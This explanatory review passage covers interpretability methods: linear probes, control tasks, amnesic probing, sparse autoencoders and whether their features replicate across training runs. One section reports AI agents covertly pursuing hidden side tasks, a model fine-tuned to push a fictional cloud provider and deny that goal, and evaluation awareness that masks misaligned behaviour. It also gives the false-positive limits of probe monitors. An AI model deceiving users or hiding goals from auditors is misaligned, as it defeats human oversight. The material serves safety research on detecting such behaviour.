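An activation h counts as positive if v·h is above the midpoint v·(μ₁ + μ₀)/2. This method requires no optimisation and few examples. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used 16 pairs of prompts.

Logistic regression looks for the weights w and offset b that predict the labels best. Its estimate of the probability that the concept is present is

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

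Training minimises the average of −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p) over the examples, where y is 1 or 0, plus a penalty λ|w|² that keeps the weights small.

The two directions differ when something else varies within the classes along a direction that overlaps with the concept's. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and truth raises the first by 2 and leaves the second alone. Within each class, the topic of the statement makes both coordinates vary together, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The difference of means, v, is then (2, 0). With plenty of normally distributed data, logistic regression approaches the direction Σ⁻¹v, where Σ is the covariance within the classes, and here that is proportional to (1, −0.8). The second coordinate contains no information about truth by itself, but subtracting 0.8 times it from the first cancels much of the noise, and accuracy rises from 84%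 to 95%.

*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) states that v and Σ⁻¹v point the same way exactly when v is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying v by Σ only rescales it. In practice the fitted directions are often close. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them for two concepts in a Llama and a Qwen model. Their cosine similarity averaged 0.98 or more for compassion, where the classes separated well, but only 0.80 for honesty in Qwen, where the classes overlapped.

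A direction that classifies statements more accurately can be less effective for changing the model. In the example, adding (1, −0.8) to an activation would alter the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with truth. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark learned directions from statements about cities, then added them to activations while the model classified false statements about Spanish vocabulary. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model treats false statements like true ones, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13. In the 70B model, however, the scores were 0.58 and 0.55.

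Sadeghi and Becker tested a series of directions between Σ⁻¹v and v in three newer models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it. The best detectors reached 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. For truthfulness, with side effects on unrelated text held equal, the best detector shifted the models' answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference of means did. For sentiment, it did about as well as the difference of means. It therefore makes sense to fit one direction for detecting a concept and to test separately which direction to use for changing it.

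### Perfect accuracy on meaningless labels

Take 1,000 activations from a residual stream with 8,192 dimensions and label each one by tossing a coin. Write the activations as the rows of a matrix X and the labels as a vector y of +1s and −1s. A linear probe separates them perfectly if its weights satisfy

Xw = y.

This is a system of 1,000 equations with 8,192 unknowns. If the activations are linearly independent, the system has a solution for every possible y, so the probe will reach 100% accuracy on the training data whatever the labels mean.

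More data reduces this freedom quite abruptly. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* sets out Thomas Cover's formula for the fraction of all labellings that a linear boundary can separate. In 8,192 dimensions, that fraction is 100% for up to 8,192 examples, about half for 16,384, and roughly one in a million for 17,000.

Few studies have that many examples, so the first safeguard is to count only accuracy on held-out data. *To See or To Please* (2026) shows how well this works. It assigned random labels to 1,000 activations from each of three vision-language models, then fitted the same kind of probe that it used to detect whether the model had received the image. Held-out accuracy on the random labels never exceeded 53% at any layer, while the real probes peaked at 99% or more.

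Regularisation also helps, because the penalty λ, or reducing the number of dimensions first, makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents of the training set. One should choose the strength of the regularisation on the training data, since trying many values on the evaluation set makes it training data too.

Neither measure would have revealed the problem with the probe that learned the layout of benchmark questions, because layout predicts the label just as well on held-out questions from the same sources. A baseline classifier trained only on the raw text can help detect such problems. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains one on short character sequences. If the baseline predicts the label as well as the probe does, the label may follow from the wording, and the probe's success is weak evidence that the model represents anything more abstract.

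### Control tasks and selectivity

Held-out data can also miss memorisation, because the same words recur in it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this with parts of speech in ELMo, a language model that predates the dominance of transformers. A probe might learn a general property such as "noun", or it might recognise each word and memorise its usual tag. To measure how easy the second strategy is, they gave every distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar is useless for this control task, but memorised words carry over to new sentences. Their measure is

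selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe with 95% accuracy on the real task and 80% on random labels has a selectivity of 15 percentage points. The 80% means the probe could have reached most of its real-task accuracy by memorising, though it doesn't prove that it did. A second probe with 94% and 50% would have a selectivity of 44 points, and I would trust it more despite its slightly lower accuracy on the real task.

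Hewitt and Liang found differences nearly this large between linear probes and probes built as small MLPs:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Shrinking the MLP barely reduced its accuracy. Training on fewer examples and penalising large weights could also improve selectivity, but dropout, the most popular regularisation method for probes at the time, did not reliably do so. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. ELMo's first layer had the higher accuracy, 97.2% against 96.6%, but its second layer had the higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0.

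A control task is useful only if it preserves the suspected shortcut. Shuffling labels example by example would not have revealed memorised words, because a word would no longer have a consistent tag to memorise. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching an activation from a written-out chain of reasoning into another run will succeed. Early activations succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles labels only among activations at the same position, which preserves the position shortcut. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

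*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels reflects only the probe. Activations may encode each word's identity so clearly that any competent probe can learn the random tags. The paper's own probe scored 74.5% on these tags, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation seems right to me, and it fits Hewitt and Liang's explanation of the difference between ELMo's two layers, which is that word identity may be easier to read from the first. Selectivity depends on both the probe and the representation, so it is safest to use it for comparing probes at one site.

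### Present but unused

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present. The model may have computed it for an earlier step and never use it again, or it may be a by-product of something else. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed to remove the information and see whether the model gets worse at its task. They trained a linear probe with direction w and deleted the component of every activation along it:

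h̃ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w.

Other directions may still encode the same property, so they trained a new probe on the edited representations, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common label. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions.

They tested BERT, a Google model from 2018 that predicts words from the context on both sides. A probe could read a word's part of speech from the last layer with 92% accuracy. Removing this information reduced the accuracy of BERT's word predictions from 94% to 62%, while removing random directions reduced it only to 90%. A probe could also identify the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing that information left word prediction accuracy at 94%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removing the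 property reduced prediction accuracy.

Six properties are too few to establish the absence of a correlation, and the method has other weaknesses. For grammatical relations between words, it removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7%, but deleting as many random directions reduced it to 12%, so most of the drop came from the number of dimensions removed. Unchanged accuracy is ambiguous too because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information in redundant form or reach the same answer by another route. The results also depend on whether the words to be predicted are hidden. When Elazar and colleagues hid them, as in most of BERT's training, removing information about the ends of phrases reduced accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for random directions. Patching activations from one run into another tests more directly whether the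 model uses a property.

### How much work may the probe do?

An MLP probe inserts a nonlinear step between the activations and the prediction:

p = σ(w₂·g(W₁h + b₁) + b₂),

where g might replace negative numbers with zero. The argument for such probes is that some features are not single directions. On the circle of weekdays, for example, no single direction separates Monday and Thursday from the other days, but a small MLP can.

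The argument against powerful probes is that they may do the computation themselves. Hewitt and Liang note that if a representation preserves all the information in the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it. For example, an MLP might learn to add two numbers from activations that encode only the digits, so its success would not show that the model had computed the sum. Barez and colleagues cite a more extreme 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues, in which a sufficiently complex mapping could match even a randomly initialised network to a chosen causal model.

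As a compromise, Voita and Titov proposed in 2020 to score a probe by its minimum description length, which combines its errors with its complexity. A property that a simple probe can read from few examples gets a shorter description than one that requires an elaborate probe, even if the final accuracy is the same.

Specifying a probe's purpose resolves much of the dispute over whether it should be linear. Someone who claims that a model represents a concept should prefer a linear probe, or at least show that a nonlinear probe isn't computing the concept itself. A probe used as a monitor only has to work on new cases. For instance, Saglam and colleagues trained an MLP on final-layer activations to recognise harmful and adversarial prompts, with an overall accuracy of 96.7%. Its value as a filter does not depend on whether the model or the MLP computed the distinction.

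### Probes on large current models

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive recent test of probes as monitors. Its dataset contains 163,016 transcripts, half of which include a statement that the model should know to be false because the preceding text contradicts it. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of "Yes" or "No". Either reply can be honest or deceptive, depending on what came before, so a probe cannot detect deception from the word alone. The probes used activations from six layers, spaced evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth.

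The main test had little in common with the training data. AI agents worked on ordinary tasks in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated environments, and in some runs they also had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest language model that monitored the agents by reading their actions. The difference was greater at a threshold that allowed 1% false positives. There, one of the probes on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task had begun than the language model Kimi K3 did.

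This comparison favours the probes in that an agent's activations can reflect its secret instructions, while the monitors did not see its system prompt. However, a probe that only detected the instructions would also have flagged the steps before the side task began, and those flags counted as false positives. Hollinsworth and colleagues also set the thresholds on the test data, so the false-positive rate could be higher in real use.

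Nonlinearity made little difference on most of the larger models, where the AUROCs of four types of probe were within 0.05 of one another. The exception was Kimi K3, on which averaged linear probes scored 0.89, averaged MLPs 0.94, and two designs that combine many layers and tokens 0.98.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested lies that a reader could not detect from the text alone. They trained a version of Qwen3.6-27B to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider, to deny having this goal, and to behave normally with free-tier customers. The probe detected 94% of the false denials with 2% false positives, but it flagged only 2% of the denials when the system prompt described the user as a free-tier customer. The researchers suggest that the model does not believe it has the goal when serving free-tier customers. If so, an auditor who questions the model only in that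 setting will not find the goal.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect poorly at the low false-positive rates needed in practice. *AgentDecept* (2026) replayed the transcripts of Gemini agents through GLM-4.7-Flash and trained linear probes on layer 27 to find falsified information. The AUROC was 0.979, close to the best result on SHADE-Arena. At a 2% false-positive rate on neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the transcripts with falsification, and at 1% it caught only 18.9%. With a million turns a day, even the stricter threshold would produce up to 10,000 false alarms daily.

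Evaluation awareness is even harder to find. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) compared ten probes on a model that emits a marker to signal this awareness. Using activations taken just before the model begins its reasoning, the best probe had a median AUROC of only 0.661 across four benchmarks. Another direction scored 0.931 on one of the benchmarks but below chance on ordinary user chats. Broader training data can sometimes prevent such failures on new kinds of text. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) varied the style of the training examples and raised the AUROC of deception probes on unseen writing styles to about 0.98 in two sizes of Gemma 3.

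## Finding unlisted concepts with sparse dictionaries

A probe can find only concepts for which someone has collected labelled examples, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a large set of learned directions, called a dictionary, using only a few directions at a time. If the model stores many sparse features in superposition, each direction should learn to represent one feature, and a person can then inspect the dictionary to see which concepts it contains.

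### From an activation to a few active latents

The encoder of an SAE turns an activation h into a much longer vector z, and the decoder turns z into an approximation ĥ of the original:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is a latent, and σ is a function that sets most latents to zero. Column i of W_dec is a vector dᵢ, the direction of latent i, so the second equation amounts to

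h ≈ b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Apart from the constant b_dec, this is the weighted sum of the linear representation hypothesis. Training adjusts the two matrices and the two offsets to minimise, on average over many activations,

|h − ĥ|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …).

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active latents, with λ setting the balance. The aim is to limit the number of active latents, known as L0, but gradient descent cannot reduce a count directly because a small change in the weights almost never changes it. The second term therefore uses the sum of the latents' sizes, known as the L1 penalty. Barez and colleagues point out that halving every latent and doubling every direction would halve this penalty without reducing the number of active latents. Fixing the length of each direction at 1 prevents this.

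In the earlier example of three features at 120 degrees, an SAE that used the same three directions to read and rebuild the vector would return the original vector if one feature was active, but a vector half as long if two were.

Classical sparse coding, which dates from vision research in the 1990s, solves a new optimisation problem for every input. An SAE's encoder computes the sparse code in one step, which makes the approach practical for language models.

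### Which latents stay active

In the first SAEs for language models, σ was the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Together with the L1 penalty, it makes every active latent too weak. Take a single latent whose correct strength is a. Minimising (a − z)² + λz gives

z = a − λ/2,

so with λ = 0.4 a feature of strength 1 gets a latent of 0.8. This is called shrinkage.

TopK SAEs avoid it by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest latents for each token. But k is the same for every token, although some tokens presumably need more latents than others. BatchTopK therefore keeps the B·k largest latents across a batch of B activations, so the number can vary between tokens. After training, it uses a single threshold to select latents, because selecting them across a batch would make the latents of one text depend on the other texts in the batch.

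JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold. It sets activations below the threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. An ordinary ReLU can suppress weak interference only by subtracting from every activation, which also weakens the strong ones. Gated SAEs solve the same problem with two computations, one to determine whether a latent is active and one to determine how strongly.

The table applies these rules to invented readings of four latents at two tokens. For the ReLU row, we assume that training shifts every reading down by 0.4. Both TopK rows use k = 2. The JumpReLU thresholds are 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.15.

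| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Readings | 2.0, 1.6, 1.2, 0.2 | 1.0, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| ReLU with L1 | 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK | 2.0, 1.6, 0, 0 | 1.0, 0.3, 0, 0 |
| BatchTopK | 2.0, 1.6, 1.2, 0 | 1.0, 0, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU | 2.0, 1.6, 0, 0.2 | 1.0, 0, 0, 0 |

According to Barez and colleagues, JumpReLU SAEs have the best reported reconstruction at equal sparsity but need the most tuning, while TopK SAEs are the practical choice when compute is limited. They add that better reconstruction does not reliably make an SAE more useful, and that researchers comparing SAE types rarely check whether the differences between types are larger than those between two random seeds.

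### Site, width, sparsity and training text

The first step in training an SAE is to choose which activations to train it on. Most researchers have used the residual stream in the middle layers, where Barez and colleagues expect the richest features. For MLPs, they recommend a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the MLP's output from its input.

The dictionary's width (its number of latents) is often 4 to 8 times the number of dimensions in middle layers and up to 16 times in late ones. Some dictionaries are far wider, and the number of weights grows in proportion to the width. Google's Gemma 2 9B has a residual stream of 3,584 dimensions, so an SAE for one of its layers has about 117 million weights with 16,000 latents and about 7.5 billion with a million latents, nearly as many as the model itself.

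The best sparsity depends on the purpose. TopK SAEs commonly keep between 32 and 150 latents per token. Fewer are easier for a person to read through, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that classifiers built on latents improved when more were active, whereas width made little difference. Steering means changing a model's output by editing its activations. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found that very sparse SAEs, with about ten active latents per token, steered about as well as denser ones, although earlier work had suggested that sparser SAEs were better.

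The training text limits what the dictionary can contain. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens adds almost nothing to the average reconstruction error, so training puts little pressure on the SAE to represent it with a latent. An SAE may also come from a slightly different model than the one under study. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), for example, used dictionaries from the base model for the instruction-following version of Gemma 2 2B, because Google had not published any for that version.

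### Dead latents, splitting, absorption and reconstruction error

A dead latent never or almost never activates. In a poorly tuned SAE, 10 to 50% of the latents may be dead, and the share can be higher at large scale. When Anthropic trained a dictionary of 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, about 65% were dead. A latent can die because its initial direction points where there are few activations, or because a strong sparsity penalty pushes its activation to zero early in training. Common remedies are to raise the penalty gradually and to reinitialize dead latents using examples that the SAE reconstructs badly.

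Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several in a larger one. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a latent for the word "bank" splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. This is an improvement if the original latent mixed two meanings. But splitting can also produce narrow detectors for particular words, with no single latent representing the general concept. Splitting also means that a dictionary has no natural size at which it is complete.

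Absorption is harder to notice. A latent may seem to detect words that start with S but fail to activate on "short", because a separate latent for "short" also represents its first letter. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose that s is the direction for "starts with S", that w is a direction for everything else about "short", and that the two are at right angles and have length 1. The activation for "short" is then s + w. With one latent for each direction, the L1 penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent with direction (s + w)/√2 and strength 1.41 reconstructs the activation equally well, with a penalty proportional to only 1.41. Training therefore favours a general latent with exceptions, which is unreliable for monitoring the concept. To find the exceptions, one can train a linear probe for the same concept and look for inputs where the probe responds and the latent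 does not.

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, address absorption by changing the loss. They order the latents and require the first few to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then the first few hundred, and so on. If ĥ₍ₘ₎ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the loss includes

|h − ĥ₍ₘ₁₎|² + |h − ĥ₍ₘ₂₎|² + …

for increasing sizes m₁, m₂ and so on. In the example, suppose that the smallest dictionary contains the latent for S but not the one for "short". If the S latent stays silent on "short", the squared error of this dictionary is |s + w|² = 2. If it becomes active, the error is |w|² = 1. The general latent now has a reason to respond wherever its concept applies.

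Every SAE leaves out part of the activation. One way to measure the effect is to run the model on the reconstructions and divide the increase in its prediction loss by the increase when zeros replace the activations. This ratio can make an SAE look better than it is. If the loss is normally 2, rises to 2.4 with the reconstructions and rises to 10 with zeros, the ratio is only 5%, but a language model with a loss of 2.4 is much weaker than one with a loss of 2. It is more informative to compare the model with one trained using less computing power. In 2024, OpenAI replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million latents and found that it predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

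For steering, there is a way around this error. Jørgensen and Hansen set latent i to a chosen value α, decode, and add back the part h − ĥ that the SAE had missed. The result simplifies to

h + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ,

so the reconstruction error cancels and only the component along one direction changes. It does not cancel when someone reads the active latents as a complete account of what the model represents. Whatever the SAE missed is absent from that account.

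### Labels written by another model

No one can describe tens of thousands of latents by hand, so a language model usually does it. The procedure is to run the SAE over a large body of text, collect the passages where a latent is most active, and ask the language model what they have in common. The resulting label then has to predict the latent's behaviour on other passages. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe three ways to score it:

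- In simulation, a language model reads the label and predicts how active the latent will be on each token. The score depends on the correlation with the real activations.
- In detection, it picks out the passages in which the latent is active somewhere.
- In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain tokens marked and has to judge whether these are the tokens on which the latent is active.

Simulation was the original method, but it is expensive. Fuzzing costs less and correlates with it.

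A good score shows that the label predicts when the latent is active. To test whether it also shows that the SAE has found something the network learned, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with random weights, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version they randomized all the weights, in another they kept the token embeddings and randomized the rest, and in a third they used the models' original weights from before training. As a further control, they gave the trained models a new random vector for each occurrence of each token, so that a word had no consistent representation.

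In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped across layers, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction quality also differed less between the trained and random networks than between either one and the control. But in the smallest models, random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones, and earlier studies of a one-layer transformer and of models trained on chess games had found clear differences between the two.

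Random networks may earn high scores because many of their latents respond to only one token or a handful. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as one would expect if these layers represent more abstract features. In random networks it was generally lower and did not grow in this way. A random network still gives each occurrence of "bank" a similar vector, so a latent that responds to it can earn a high score with the label "the word 'bank'". That label correctly describes the text, but not anything the network has learned. A trained model's score therefore means little until one has compared it with a randomised copy's score and checked that the latents respond to more than single words.

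Labels based on strong examples also don't show how a latent affects the model's output. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, propose reading this from the weights by multiplying the latent's direction by the unembedding matrix, which shows which tokens the latent would make more likely. For one latent in layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B, the top tokens included "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". They then tested whether each latent's top tokens formed a coherent group. On average, about a quarter of the latents passed in the two Gemma 2 models they examined.

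Liu and Deng set their thresholds at the median values of one layer, so the exact share is somewhat arbitrary. A latent for deception, for example, could also fail the test because no particular words go with it. But the latents that passed had the predicted effect. Liu and Deng switched them off one at a time in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared each with a latent from the same layer that had failed. Removing the latent that had passed changed the score of its top token more in 88 to 100% of the pairs, depending on the layer and model. They suggest that many of the latents that failed direct attention in later layers, a role that a list of typical passages would not reveal.

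### Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and the open suites

Until 2024, it was unclear whether SAEs would work on commercial models. That May, Anthropic reported training dictionaries with up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations. OpenAI published its results for GPT-4 a month later. Both models are now obsolete, and outsiders could not repeat the experiments because neither company had released its model's weights.

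Most research now uses published collections of SAEs for open models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) contains more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2, with 16,000 to about a million latents each. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2 (2025), covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Llama Scope (2024) contains 256 TopK SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,000 or 128,000 latents each. For models above 10 billion parameters, Barez and colleagues name the two Gemma collections as the main open resources. SAEs can also be trained on larger networks. In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire released SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Each of these covers a single layer, and covering every layer of such a model would be a much larger project.

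### Tests against simpler methods

If SAEs break activations into the concepts a model uses, a classifier built on their latents should need fewer examples and be harder to mislead than an ordinary probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or addresses in Manhattan. For each task, they trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

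Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a researcher who tries several methods and picks the one that does best on validation data would get better test results with SAE classifiers among the options. They chose this design because comparing the best of many SAE classifiers with a single ordinary probe would have been unfair, since the best of many will look good by luck. With plenty of balanced data, SAE classifiers scored highest on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding them slightly lowered the average test score. They brought no average improvement with scarce data or unbalanced classes either. When some of the training labels were wrong, an SAE classifier did not beat ordinary logistic regression on average.

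Ordinary probes also generalised better than SAE classifiers to altered test data, such as sentences translated into another language. To recognise the phrase "living room", the SAE classifier relied on a latent for living rooms but also on one for materials in scientific experiments. The latents' labels exposed this mistake, and removing all but the most relevant latent improved the AUROC on the altered data by 0.024. Exposing such mistakes is an advantage of SAEs, though Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could reveal many of the same problems in a dataset.

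Wu and colleagues compared methods for detecting and steering concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took 500 concepts per site from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents. This should have favoured the SAEs, since every concept nominally had its own latent. A language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept, half of which contained it. A second model rated the steered texts from 0 to 2 on fluency, relevance to the instruction and presence of the concept, and the steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. The table gives averages over four layers.

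| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

(LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights.)

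Choosing the latent with labelled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the automatic labels caused much of the failure in detection. The latents were still barely better than counting words, which doesn't use the model's activations. Better selection did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss more abstract concepts, which puts SAEs at a disadvantage in both tests.

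Jørgensen and Hansen tried to remove this disadvantage. They labelled latents in Gemma 2 9B using posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for latents that were active on many tokens of posts with that tag and few tokens of other posts. After discarding tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents that seemed to have little influence on the output, they kept the 50 best matches in each forum. Steering with these latents scored close to LoRA for several forums, but below prompting.

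This comparison favours the SAEs, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench and its more awkward concepts, while the SAEs were tested on simple topics selected because some latent matched them well. Prompting also scored higher on the new topics than on the old ones, so they were probably easier. The result is more convincing on the concept score alone, where steering with latents nearly matched prompting. This suggests that a well-labelled latent does control its topic, and that the remaining gap comes mostly from damage to fluency and relevance. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and recommend it for research more than for products.

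### What the laboratories still use dictionaries for

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the results of a similar test on detecting harmful intent in users' messages. A linear probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of messages absent from its training data. Classifiers built on a few SAE latents could fit the training data but generalised worse. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

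In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a broader change in the team's strategy. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and instead worked directly on safety problems and measured its progress by experiment. One of the post's examples is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from its activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The post presents this as a case where a single direction for a known concept was enough to reveal this behaviour, without a full account of the network. The team did not stop working on SAEs. Callum McDougall, who co-wrote the post, is also the first author of Gemma Scope 2.

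Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long tried to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, has moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the past year the team has turned to work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misaligned intentions that a model does not put into words. Cammarata, at Goodfire, raises a more radical objection in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that the neurons of modern networks are intelligible enough to study directly, without a second model to untangle them.

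The best defence of SAEs is that the comparisons all start from a concept someone has already named. Barez and colleagues also recommend supervised methods for such concepts, and reserve SAEs for finding out which features exist. Researchers cannot use a difference of means to discover that they should look for evaluation awareness. None of the tests above measures how well SAEs find unnamed concepts, so their value for exploration is still largely an open question despite the negative results.

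Anthropic researchers use sparse dictionaries in this way, according to the company's *Circuits Updates* (2026). They start from transcripts in which a model behaves worryingly, look at the active latents, and find some that point to general tendencies, such as distress or awareness of being evaluated. They can then use these latents as probes on other transcripts. The main difficulty is that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of active latents, many of which concern syntax or individual words.

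One remedy, developed in Anthropic's fellowship programme, is to average the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation and train the SAE on the averages. The researchers tested this on the middle layer of Qwen 2.5 7B. In one example, the model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest latents of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest latent of the turn-averaged SAE concerned incorrect answers to number puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the turn-averaged latents as a description of the turn in 77% of comparisons. They were less useful for identifying a turn from among ten, succeeding 74% of the time against 95% for ordinary latents, because ordinary latents often identify specific words that occurred in the turn.

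## Whether a retrained dictionary finds the same features

When Anthropic's researchers turn a latent for distress into a probe, they use a latent from a single training run, which began with random weights. If a second run on the same activations produced different latents, the first set would partly reflect its random start, and the latents would not be statistically identifiable. Researchers can test this by training again with another seed and comparing the dictionaries.

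### Matching the latents of two runs

Latents have no fixed order, so latent 17 in one run has no special relation to latent 17 in another. Researchers therefore compare the latents' directions. If the unit vectors dᵢ and d′ⱼ are the directions of latent i in the first run and latent j in the second, their cosine similarity is the dot product dᵢ·d′ⱼ.

The simplest rule gives each latent its best match in the other run, even if several latents end up with the same partner. One-to-one matching instead uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair every latent with a different partner so that the average similarity is as high as possible. Suppose the first run has one latent for investment banks and another for banks in general, and both have a cosine of 0.8 with the second run's only bank latent. The first rule counts both as found again, while one-to-one matching counts only one. In practice the choice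 matters little. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the sets of latents matched by the two rules overlapped by 98%.

Most studies count two features, one from each dictionary, as the same if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. Chance matches are unlikely at this threshold because unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* by randomly rotating one of two dictionaries, which preserves the angles between its features but destroys any correspondence with the other. No pair reached 0.7 after the rotation.

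### Early results on seeds and widths

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They matched the latents of the two SAEs twice, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this strict criterion, 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in one SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

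Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. Yet its cosine similarity with the latent it was paired with in the other run was 0.10. The labels in a single dictionary therefore don't show which latents would reappear in a retrained dictionary.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, varied the dictionary size instead of the seed. They trained SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2 and inserted latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Adding a latent with no close match in the smaller dictionary usually reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had lacked some information. The dictionary with 1,536 latents had 657 such unmatched latents, including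 one for "make sure".

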